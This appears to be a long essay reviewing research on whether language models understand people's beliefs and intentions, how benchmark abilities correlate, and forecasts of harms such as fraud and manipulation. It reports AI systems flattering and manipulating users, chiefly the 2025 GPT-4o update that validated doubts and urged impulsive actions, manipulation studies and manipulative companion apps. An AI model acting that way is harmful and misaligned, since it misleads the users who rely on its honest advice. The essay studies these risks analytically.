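Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. Each works like a cloakroom ticket, where one copy of the number stays with the coat and the guest keeps the other. The model can leave the information about each drink where it is and retrieve it when a question requires it, without having to predict the question.

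To test this account, the researchers ran the model on a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and she fills it with tea. They then copied the activity at the last token of the second prompt into the first. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases they tried, while copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer".

Carla does not believe the cup contains beer in either story. But the activity from the second story should carry the mark "first drink" at that stage, and the first drink in the original story is beer. It is hard to see why a model that had memorised answers, or merely associated Carla with coffee, would mistakenly answer "beer".

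A third lookback handles what the characters can see. When asked what Bob believes is in Carla's cup, the model should answer "coffee" if the story says he can observe her and "unknown" if he cannot. The model forms a mark for this relation at the sentence that states it, leaves one copy there and carries another to the question. When the copies match, the model retrieves information about Carla, probably her ordering mark, and uses it to fill in what Bob knows.

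The researchers tested this by copying activity from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't. Between layers 24 and 31, copying the activity for only the visibility sentence or only the question did not work. Copying both did, as expected if the two tickets have to match.

This is good evidence of a procedure that works for new combinations of people and drinks. But the prompt stated that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and instructed the model to answer "unknown" otherwise. Llama may have been applying that rule, whereas nobody tells a model talking to Ruth how she came by her beliefs. Also, the characters in these stories either know what a container holds or have no idea, so none of them holds a false belief, as Sally does. Prakash and colleagues did find preliminary signs of the same procedure in stories with false beliefs, including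 the ones about Noor.

The researchers also chose models that were good at the task. Llama-3-70B answered 92% of questions correctly when the stories mentioned visibility, compared with 39% for Gemma-3-27B and 31% for Llama-3.1-8B. The weaker models may use part of the same procedure or something else.

### Belief and reality in one place

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how models with about 7 billion parameters process stories about characters with mistaken beliefs. In a typical story, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is red. The researchers varied the order of the two clauses so that repeating the last colour would not reliably give the right answer.

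The researchers found that the models store a colour in a "slot" that does not label it as belief or reality, since altering the slot changed answers about reality as much as answers about Anna. A separate "router", active when the model processes the question, selects which colour to read. When the researchers copied the router's activity from a question about reality into a question about Anna, the answer changed from blue to red. The copied activity did not carry over the colour from the other story.

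A computer search chose the activity to copy, and copying activity found this way can change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues therefore also removed the router's activity during ordinary questions, which confirmed that the models rely on it. When a story described only what a character had seen, changing whose action the character saw changed the answer in 99% of cases.

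This machinery may not be specifically social. The researchers report that models use the same arrangement for fiction, hypothetical situations and other times, so a model may handle "Anna thinks the cup is blue" much like "in the film, the cup is blue". Prakash and colleagues likewise think that lookbacks are a general tool for recalling information. The belief tracking can still be real, since people also use ordinary memory to keep track of what their friends know. But finding the machinery is weaker evidence of social understanding than its discoverers' examples might suggest.

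Models could have learned to track beliefs from predicting text alone. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that Pythia-1B, a small model, had developed attention heads for tracking beliefs before any training to follow instructions, and that its ability to reason about beliefs developed alongside them. This supports the prediction argument, at least for simple statements about who believes what.

### Damaging a few parameters

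In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed models' parameters rather than their activity. They estimated which parameters most affected performance on false-belief stories, excluded those that mattered most for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the remaining sensitive ones with average values. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters substantially lowered its theory-of-mind scores, while random changes did not.

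Most of the damaged models also did worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and at repeating a passage of text, especially a long one. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way these models encode the positions of words. This damage could make a model worse at reading any text, including the Sally story, so the lower scores don't show that these parameters contain the model's theory of mind.

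The scores for each kind of story also fit this less exciting explanation. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after the damage. The first two columns of scores are for stories in which a person finds a mislabelled container and either doesn't look inside (first column) or does (second column).

| Model | Has not looked | Has looked | Average of all eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
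| Llama-3-8B | 66 → 32 | 42 → 50 | 62 → 49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88 → 96 | 41 → 17 | 61 → 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19 → 55 | 58 → 46 | 38 → 38 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 74 → 73 | 51 → 41 | 62 → 63 |

The damage made two models better at the false-belief version but worse at the version where the person had looked inside, so they may just have become more likely to repeat the label. Jamba, which encodes position differently, showed no overall decline. The researchers tried many amounts of damage and reported the one that lowered each model's score the most, so the declines are probably somewhat exaggerated.

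### What a user wants or feels

The experiments on beliefs all concern characters in stories, but Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked inside the model for a representation of what the person writing to it wants. In each message, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. Some say they are proud of it and others ask for blunt criticism, but all the messages about the same object end with identical words. Kwon trained a probe on seven ways of expressing each wish and tested it on an eighth.

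The probe was right every time in all six models, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. When the message only hinted at the wish, by calling the object a birthday present for the writer's mother or part of a portfolio, the probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time. But the word-counting classifier was now right 65% of the time, so some of the probe's success may come from associations with birthdays and portfolios.

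The models often failed to act on the information. Qwen2.5-3B offered unrequested feedback to about 35% of the people who only wanted recognition, and two of the other five models had a similar problem. Pushing Qwen's activity towards recognition cut that figure to 2%. However, a push that strong can make a model ignore an explicit request, so it may make the model more appreciative of everybody rather than help it act on what each person wants.

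Most of these models are small, because the companies that run the largest ones rarely let outsiders record the models' internal activity. Anthropic can study its own models, and *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), which adapted the same method, the earlier study identified 171 such concepts that become active in appropriate situations and change the model's behaviour when researchers strengthen them.

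*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that a model could learn from human writing how fear, anger and shame are related without having emotions itself, and that successful steering doesn't rule this out. As with role-play, this casts doubt on whether Claude is afraid, but hardly on whether it can recognise fear, since people also learn a good deal about emotions from books.

But recognising the concept of fear is only part of understanding a frightened person. Ruth might be afraid for her son, or she might be describing a horror film that bored her. The model has to attach the fear to the right person, as Llama attaches coffee to Carla's cup, and then connect it to what that person knows.

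### Which kind of understanding this supports

Findings like these could support the claim that a model understands in the second sense, by having an internal model of how mental states cause behaviour. Unlike test scores, they can distinguish a machine that looks up stored answers, like Block's, from one that works them out. For the simplest stories, the findings of Prakash and colleagues make pure memorisation very hard to believe.

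However, the evidence that models link what Sally saw to what she believes is better than the evidence that they link her belief to what she does. To test the second link, Zhu and colleagues applied the direction they had found with questions about belief to questions about action. Mistral's accuracy for mistaken characters rose from 30% to 40%, so belief and action are connected, but perhaps not strongly. Steele and colleagues did not test action at all. GPT-5 also had trouble with this second link in the case of Mary and the mouldy crisps.

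A model could use lookbacks in conversation, but the task is much harder there because people rarely spell out who can see what. Ruth may mention on Monday that she hasn't read the council's letter, and on Thursday ask a question that makes sense only if she still hasn't. To answer her well, a model needs to work out what she has seen, remember it and notice that it matters. Researchers have so far traced these steps only in stories a few sentences long that state most of what the model needs, with lines such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions".

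These findings are not evidence about conscious experience, as Prakash and colleagues say. And people who use "understanding" to mean reliable behaviour will give little weight to a correct representation unless the model acts on it. Researchers could tell from Qwen's internal activity that the person with the birdhouse wanted it admired, but Qwen might still have offered tips for improving it.

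## Whether narrow and broad abilities rise together

A model that really has the ability a test measures, such as imitating Moshfegh or keeping track of what Noor believes about the milk, may still be unable to explain a joke or notice that Ruth is worried about her son. Researchers can check whether such abilities go together by giving many models many tests and seeing whether the same models do well on all of them.

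### One factor behind many scores

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, might each measure a separate ability, or they might all measure the same one. *AI Cartography* (2026) writes out both possibilities as equations. The second is the one-factor model, in which model i's score on test j is:

yᵢⱼ = λⱼ × gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the model's general factor, which affects its score on every test. The loading λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and eᵢⱼ is everything specific to the test, including luck. Statisticians usually rescale the scores and g to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With that scaling, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings if the specific parts are unrelated.

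In an invented example, a test of style imitation has a loading of 0.9 and a test of social understanding has one of 0.7. The correlation between them is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so style scores account for about 40% (0.63²) of the variation among models in social understanding. A model one standard deviation above average on style would, on average, be 0.63 standard deviations above average on social understanding. But if scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of such models will be below average on social understanding.

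### What researchers found when they compared models

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than a single one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. The correlation between predicting text and reasoning was only 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.53. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, the two best models at predicting text, were mediocre at the other two abilities. With so few models, the statistical fit was poor, although a second method gave much the same factors.

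Predicting text is probably the closest thing in that study to imitating a style, but it is not very close. Burnell and colleagues note that they did not test creative tasks such as writing poetry or novels.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports a much stronger general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and common sense. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, with one factor accounting for 75%.

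These studies disagree partly because they used different tests, as the *ADELE technical blog* points out. If eight out of ten tests are about mathematics, the "general" factor will mostly reflect mathematical ability. Even when one factor fits a set of tests well overall, some of those tests may be only weakly correlated with each other. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single component accounts for 90% of the variation across five benchmarks, yet the correlation between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge is 0.04. Some correlations in that study are based on as few as five models, so this one may be due to chance.

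In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI also found a large general component, but a less dominant one that accounts for about half the variation. Models that are good at operating software but bad at vision and advanced mathematics score high on a weaker second component, which is only borderline significant. Several versions of Claude score highest on it, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness".

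### The missing social tests

These findings provide little evidence about social understanding, because the researchers mostly didn't test it. Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests don't cover it, and Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median correlation was an impressive 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, but predicting a coding score from a mathematics score is very different from predicting tact.

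*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) is a partial exception. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including sarcasm detection. In his preferred analysis, sarcasm detection depended most on the same factor as judging what caused an event and recognising humorous changes to names. Counting objects and parsing formulas depended more on a different factor. This is some evidence that socially relevant tasks share something beyond general ability. However, these tasks were multiple-choice, and a model can detect sarcasm without working out what anybody believes.

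*AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation. A check suggested that this factor wasn't just general capability. So models that do well at one kind of creative task tend to do well at others, but this doesn't show that they understand people.

Two older studies directly compared social and academic scores and reached opposite conclusions. *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (2024) found that 13 models' social scores correlated less with their academic test scores than those academic scores did with each other. *EQ-Bench* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.97 between its test of emotional intelligence and MMLU, the test of general knowledge and reasoning.

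A disagreement like this could come from the choice of models as well as from differences between the tests. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which inflates correlations. In the one-factor model, if researchers gave the two invented tests only to AI models that were more alike, so that g varied half as much, the correlation would fall from 0.63 to 0.32. One score would then account for only 10% of the variation in the other. A style test could therefore help predict whether a 2026 model has better social understanding than a 2020 model, but be nearly useless for comparing two of this year's models.

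Models may also rank differently on different social tests. A fairly small Qwen model beat GPT-5.5 at interpreting Chinese comments, which would be surprising if one factor determined social scores. *SocialArena* (2026) calls existing evaluations of social intelligence fragmented because each typically covers only one or a few abilities. None of the factor analyses above combines style imitation, theory of mind and pragmatics, so the loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 are still guesses.

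### Why a correlation doesn't reveal a shared mechanism

Narrow and broad abilities could rise together because larger models tend to be better at everything. Similarly, among children aged four to twelve, the taller ones tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. The one-factor equation would fit equally well if g were an ability, the number of parameters or the developer's budget.

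Kearns argues that the general factor in benchmark scores is mostly a proxy for model size. When he removed the effect of size from his data, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In his most basic analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. When he let size influence the factors and allowed for guessing and for scores levelling off, that factor split into several.

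But he seems to overstate the role of size. In his own results, size accounted for less than half of the variation in the dominant factor. That factor also split when he adjusted for guessing and levelling off but not for size, so those adjustments probably matter more than size. A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. It could come from a shared ability, or from something else that differs between models, such as the amount and quality of their training data.

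Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding doesn't seem to have made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

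In the deep world, a model that improves at mathematics should also improve at social understanding, such as working out what Mr X's hiring committee believes. In the contingent world, it will improve at this only if somebody trains it to, and companies may work less on tact than on code. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not trained on, and checking whether their scores still follow general capability. Social understanding might be a good candidate, but outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on.

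Researchers can also look for shared mechanisms inside a single model. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning are functionally integrated in language models. If so, there is more reason to expect these two abilities to rise together than to expect either to rise with skill at style.

### Training for one test

Predicting one score from another is least reliable when somebody has trained the model for the first test. Suppose a model is average in every respect, and fine-tuning then raises its style score by two standard deviations. If the training affects only the part of the score that is specific to style, the model's general factor is still 0. Someone who knows only the correlation of 0.63 will predict a social score 1.26 standard deviations above average, but the model's social score will still be average.

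This plausibly describes the copies of GPT-4o that each learned to imitate one novelist. If their training also improved their social understanding a little, the right prediction is between 0 and 1.26.

If many developers do this, the test also becomes less informative about other models. Suppose they train for style by different amounts, unrelated to g, and this doubles the variance of the style scores. The correlation with the social test falls from 0.63 to 0.45, and the share of variation in one score that the other accounts for falls from 40% to 20%. If they all trained for style by the same amount, the correlation would not change. But all their models would have higher style scores, so comparing them with older models would be misleading.

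Training can even push two abilities in opposite directions. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). This makes sense because the extra training rewards useful answers instead of likely continuations. These models weren't necessarily worse at imitating an author when asked to.

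### How pragmatic skill grows during training

Comparing one model at different stages of its training avoids some of these problems, because its size stays the same. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, using a test called ALTPRAG. In one item, someone leaving work on a Friday asks a colleague, "Are you going to the gym?" The colleague could answer that she's been slacking off and needs to catch up, or she could say, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke. The model has to explain what she means by one reply and why she might prefer it to the other.

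GPT-4o wrote the conversations and reference explanations, and three of the researchers approved 650 of them. GPT-4.1 then gave explanations from 22 models a score out of ten, and also compared explanations in pairs and chose the better one. The table shows how often it chose the explanation from the later stage of training.

| Model | Instruction training beats text prediction alone | Preference training beats instruction training |
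|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 80% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72% | 77% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43% | 92% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 68% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61% | 90% |

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged around 6 out of 10 after training only on text prediction. After the final training on raters' preferences, scores were generally 8 or higher. Larger models also did better, and models trained on more text apparently did too. Qwen-3 1.7B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 6.48, while OLMo-2-7B, which is four times its size but was trained on 4 trillion, scored 6.13.

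The gains from the later stages may partly reflect better writing. A model that has learned to give clear, complete answers will write a better explanation of the gym joke, even if its understanding of the joke has not improved. Human raters mostly agreed with GPT-4.1's judgments, but the better writing could have influenced them too.

The scores before that training are harder to explain away. Yu and colleagues also repeated a test by Ruis and colleagues, in which a model only has to decide whether an indirect reply means yes or no. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had scored 57.7%, not much better than guessing. The OLMo-2 models scored between 70% and 76% without any instruction training. The test was public by then, so their training data may have included some of it, but the result suggests that predicting text teaches a model a fair amount about what speakers mean.

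In these models, pragmatic skill tended to rise with size, data and further training. The same things improve most other abilities, so the study can't distinguish between Epoch AI's two worlds. It tested whether models can explain a remark, but models that are good at judging remarks are sometimes poor at producing them.

### Expectations drawn from people

People's abilities also tend to rise together. According to Ilić and Gignac, the average correlation between two tests of mental ability in people is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. Both figures are lower than the ones they found for models, perhaps partly because the models' tests were longer and more reliable, and covered a narrower range of abilities. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation between models' scores was 0.63.

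Social skills fit this pattern less clearly, so even in people, eloquence is only moderate evidence of social insight. *EQ-Bench* notes that studies of people disagree about whether emotional intelligence and IQ are positively related, negatively related or unrelated. Some people with severe aphasia can still reason about what others believe, which shows that social reasoning can persist even when language is badly impaired.

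*EQ-Bench* argues that narrow and broad abilities should be more tightly linked in language models than in people, since most models have similar designs and learn from similarly broad text. Kearns warns against applying theories of human ability to models, because people don't train on the test questions and no scaling law predicts how well they will do.

Both arguments seem right, but about different models. Among general-purpose chatbots, which developers try to improve at everything, a high score on one test may predict the others better than it would in people. This doesn't hold for a model fine-tuned for one task, because fine-tuning can teach it a novelist's style separately from other social skills. A person can't acquire the style that way, and one who writes well has usually spent decades talking to family, friends and colleagues.

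Even a perfect correlation among models would not show how any of them compares with people. Suppose ten models rank in the same order on imitating style as on social understanding. The best of them could write a better imitation of Moshfegh than a trained writer and still be worse than most people at predicting that Mary will pay for the mouldy crisps.

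## Systems in use and forecasts of societal harm

The harms that people expect from language models depend to different degrees on skill at imitation and on understanding people. A swindler who wants an email to sound like a company's finance director needs little more than good imitation. Someone who wants a model to manipulate voters one at a time may need it to infer some of what each voter believes and wants. A model that can't make such inferences can give bad advice because it misses what the person asking has left out.

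| Harm | What the system needs | A finding that would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and mass-produced text | Convincing form | Models carry out whole frauds without human help |
| Tailored manipulation | Perhaps a working model of the target | Using the target's replies makes a model far more persuasive |
| Emotional dependence | Perhaps a working model of the user | Users get just as attached to a companion that misreads them |
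| Bad advice | Nothing, since it can follow from lacking such a model | Models ask for the missing fact without a hint |

### Fraud and mass-produced text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, commissioned by the UK government, assesses the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. The AI Governance Tracker's summary of the report lists AI-enabled fraud as an established risk and influence campaigns as an emerging one. Individual frauds are well documented, but data on how common and serious they are remain limited.

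Suppose a mother gets a call in her daughter's voice, asking for money after a car crash. If she pays, the imitation was good enough to fool one frightened parent. The case doesn't show how often such calls fail, because few people report a call they hung up on. It also doesn't show how many frauds the technology has added, since the same gang might otherwise have texted her in her daughter's name. To estimate that, investigators would need to compare, for example, fraud rates in similar places before and after the tools became available.

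Most of the social understanding in this fraud belongs to the swindler. He decided to impersonate the daughter, invent a crash and make the call urgent, and the software only had to sound like her. Similarly, people wrote the persona that GPT-4.5 used in the Turing test. A model would need more understanding of its own if it had to handle the call alone and the mother asked which hospital her daughter was in and why her husband hadn't heard.

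Swindlers can also make up for a poor understanding of their victims by sending more emails. If, for example, a generic email fooled 1 reader in 10,000 and a tailored one fooled 5 in 10,000, a million tailored emails would find 500 victims, but so would five million generic ones. If emails cost almost nothing to write and send, the swindler may not care which kind he uses. This works only when there are plenty of targets, and not when the swindler must fool the one person who authorises a company's payments.

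Forecasters of mass fraud can therefore mostly ignore theory-of-mind scores. They should raise their estimates if investigators find models carrying out whole frauds by themselves, and lower them if AI-written messages turn out to fool only the people whom the old templates would have fooled.

Convincing text doesn't necessarily have much influence on public opinion. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* mentions a study in which 77% of participants mistook text by ChatGPT for human writing. It also says the safety report found little evidence so far that people with bad intentions are using AI for manipulation, or that such material spreads far online. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful manipulation is hard to detect. But it fits the idea that propagandists always had enough text and found it harder to get people to read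 it.

### Manipulation aimed at one person

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million to 700 million in a year. The report says researchers have become more concerned about subtle manipulation, such as flattery and emotional exploitation, than about misleading content that reaches everyone. It also notes limited understanding of how AI manipulation works and whether models are as good at creating false beliefs as true ones.

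Google DeepMind tested AI manipulation in nine studies with over 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). Researchers randomly assigned participants to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, a model without that instruction, or a comparison without AI. They then measured changes in attitudes and behaviour, such as how people acted in simulated investment scenarios and which dietary supplements they preferred. Models used manipulative tactics most when instructed to, and they were least effective at influencing people on health.

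Success in one domain did not predict success in another, which is the most interesting result for forecasting. A persuader who understands people well in general should have some advantage on any subject, so the result is some evidence that the models relied on something narrower. But people may be harder to persuade on some subjects, or safety training may have made the models more careful about health. King also warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

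So far, giving models information about the listener beforehand has made them only slightly more persuasive, by less than half a point out of 100 in the largest experiment. But if a model that chooses its arguments after hearing from the listener proves far more persuasive than the same model with fixed arguments, forecasters should revise their forecasts and expect manipulation to get worse as models' social understanding improves, even if the models make no more claims per minute than they do now.

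### Emotional reliance

Tens of millions of people report using AI companion services, according to the same assessment. These people might come to depend on a chatbot, but the figure doesn't measure how many do or whether it harms them. Lonely people may be more likely to download a companion, so heavy users could be lonelier than everyone else even if the app is helping them. To test whether companions make people lonelier, researchers would have to give them to some people at random and compare those people with the others months later.

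*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating chatbots as human, is fairly cautious about the evidence. It concludes that emotional dependence may magnify the harm from an unsafe answer, because people may give more weight to advice from a trusted confidant than to the same advice from an impersonal tool. This matters most for people who turn to a companion chatbot when they are in distress. In one case it describes, users of a companion app formed romantic attachments to a chatbot, and some of these attachments became a means of selling them services or collecting their personal data.

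Users may become attached to a companion that understands little about them. The overview cites a warning by Birhane and colleagues that as models get better at imitating human communication, users may become more likely to treat them as human, and so easier to deceive or influence. If so, a convincing style can create attachment by itself. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with his keyword program, which had no model of any person. But wanting a private conversation with a program is very different from depending on it for a year, during which it will have many chances to make mistakes such as asking cheerfully about a user's father who has died.

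Some manipulation by AI companions seems to need even less insight. The overview notes that one app, Flourish, did not show the manipulative patterns that De Freitas and colleagues found in other companion apps, and concludes that such manipulation is a design choice rather than an unavoidable part of AI companionship. For example, an app could respond to every "good night" by asking why the user is leaving so soon. A programmer could have written that line in the 1960s, and removing it would not make the app any worse at understanding people.

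Researchers could test how much understanding contributes to users' dependence by comparing two AI companions that write equally warmly. One would keep accurate notes on what the user knows, wants and fears, and the other would keep notes containing mistakes. If users became just as dependent on both, forecasters should base their predictions of dependence on the number of users and the design of the apps, and give little weight to progress on theory of mind. Such an experiment would raise obvious ethical problems, which the safety assessment gives as one reason why manipulation is hard to evaluate in realistic settings.

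### Pleasing users and misreading them

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

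OpenAI uses several reward signals to score a model's answers during training, and the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A bad reply from a model trained to please is easy to mistake for a failure to understand people. Suppose a man writes at two in the morning that he is about to email his whole department about his boss. A model that misreads him may treat this as only a request for help with wording, and correct his punctuation. A model trained to please may infer that he is furious and will regret the email, and still tell him that he is brave. He sends the email in both cases, but better theory of mind would help only the first model. The second model doesn't need much insight to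 agree with him, because his message already contains his opinion of his boss.

The way OpenAI fixed the problem suggests that GPT-4o was more like the second model. Late on the Sunday, the company reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. It then restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. New instructions are unlikely to have taught the model to read people, so it could probably already give more balanced answers. This doesn't show that it understood the users it flattered, because it may have learned both to agree and to urge caution without being able to tell which a given user needed.

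OpenAI had something like a control group, which is unusual for evidence from deployment. Before the launch, it ran an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different users, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. But the test measured things like ratings and usage, not what people did after taking the model's advice, so the flattery probably helped the update pass. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and now says that was the wrong decision.

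OpenAI's account can't establish how many people the update harmed or which change was responsible. The company combined several changes and describes its explanation as an early assessment. Training the same model with and without the thumbs signal would better test that signal's effect. OpenAI had no checks for sycophancy in its launch process when it released the update, but has since added them.

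Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) expected sycophancy to remain a problem across the industry, because fixing it fully would require substantial changes to how developers train models. Better social understanding won't necessarily help, because a model that understands people better might also flatter them better if training still rewards it for pleasing them. It could agree with the man about his boss, but argue with a more sceptical user before letting them win. This forecast should change if researchers find that models with better social understanding become less sycophantic even under the same rewards.

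A separate danger is that AI systems may misread people, who often leave out what they expect a listener to work out. Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026), in *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid*, found that safety-trained models could produce stereotypes and other socially harmful content when the harm in a request was implied rather than stated. They designed their laboratory tests to provoke this, so the results show that recent models have the weakness but not how often it affects ordinary users.

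A student might ask an AI system for ways to stay awake before an exam without mentioning that he has already been awake for two days. A friend would probably ask when he last slept, and OpenAI seems to want its models to do this sort of thing. In October 2026, it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new version requires models to understand what users intend and value, instead of just following instructions literally. OpenAI acknowledges that current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

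If models began asking the student about his sleep without anyone hinting that it mattered, forecasters should expect less harm from misreading, but they would have no reason to expect less flattery.

### What company and official rules measure

The companies' rules on manipulation mostly concern its effects, and don't require anyone to test whether a model understands the people it affects.

Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. The April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold at which a model could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen during interactions with the model and be reasonably expected to cause additional harm on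 a severe scale. The framework labels the threshold "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

A model could cross that threshold whether or not it understands anyone. King's studies, which help Google DeepMind test its models, likewise measure effects on people. The framework recommends against security measures that would greatly slow innovation, on the grounds that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society can defend itself.

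By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 from its Preparedness Framework, which covers the most severe risks from its models. The company argued that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm. It said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. The old framework's highest threshold was a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, which seems severe. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but does not think this excuses OpenAI. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*,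 so its treatment of persuasion may change again.

Manipulation has already returned in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber attacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it doesn't yet estimate how likely or severe harm from manipulation would be. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which can leave traces such as coordinated accounts. It is less clear what monitoring would find in a private conversation in which someone gradually loses trust in a family member.

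The category came back partly because of the European Union. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires providers of the most advanced ones to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter describe the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. A taskforce of signatories is still discussing the details. It has considered how companies should identify scenarios of harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. At its next meeting, in July 2026, it discussed how data from real-world use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

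The company frameworks fit some of these harms badly. Google DeepMind treats manipulation as misuse, in which somebody uses a model to hurt others, and OpenAI's safety checks before the GPT-4o update also focused mostly on malicious users. But the update flattered people who were asking for help, with no malicious user involved. *Frontier Governance Framework* gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as an example of severe harm. Giving a million people slightly worse advice about their marriages may never cause an incident of that kind.

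### Whether forecasters can ignore understanding

There is a good case that forecasts of harm can be made before settling whether a model understands people. If a model persuades a pensioner to hand over her savings, her loss is the same whether the model inferred that she was lonely or sent her forty messages praising an investment. A regulator can measure how often people hand over money, while researchers still disagree about what a theory-of-mind score means. On this view, Google DeepMind is right to set its threshold by changes in belief and behaviour.

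Nobody can measure the effect on every kind of person, on every subject, for as long as people will use these systems. A forecast therefore has to extend the results to untested cases, and how far they extend depends on how the model produced them. A model that persuades by writing a lot should do worse with someone who reads only the first two lines. A model that works out what each person wants might also persuade that reader, including on subjects outside the experiment. King found that success did not carry over from one domain to another, so a reassuring result about supplements is weak evidence about pensions.

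Small differences in error rates have larger effects over long relationships. Suppose each user talks to an AI companion once a day and leaves for good after its first serious misjudgement. If the companion makes such a mistake in 1% of conversations, about 5% of users will remain after 300 days (0.99³⁰⁰), compared with about 74% if it does so in 0.1%. In a test of one conversation per person, the two companions would succeed 99% and 99.9% of the time, and a study with a few hundred participants could easily miss the difference.

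Real people forgive more than this calculation assumes, and some stay in long relationships with people who barely listen to them. A companion can also keep its users through habit, or because it is available at three in the morning. So the calculation shows only that a small gain in understanding could matter a great deal over a year, even if it goes unnoticed in a single short conversation.

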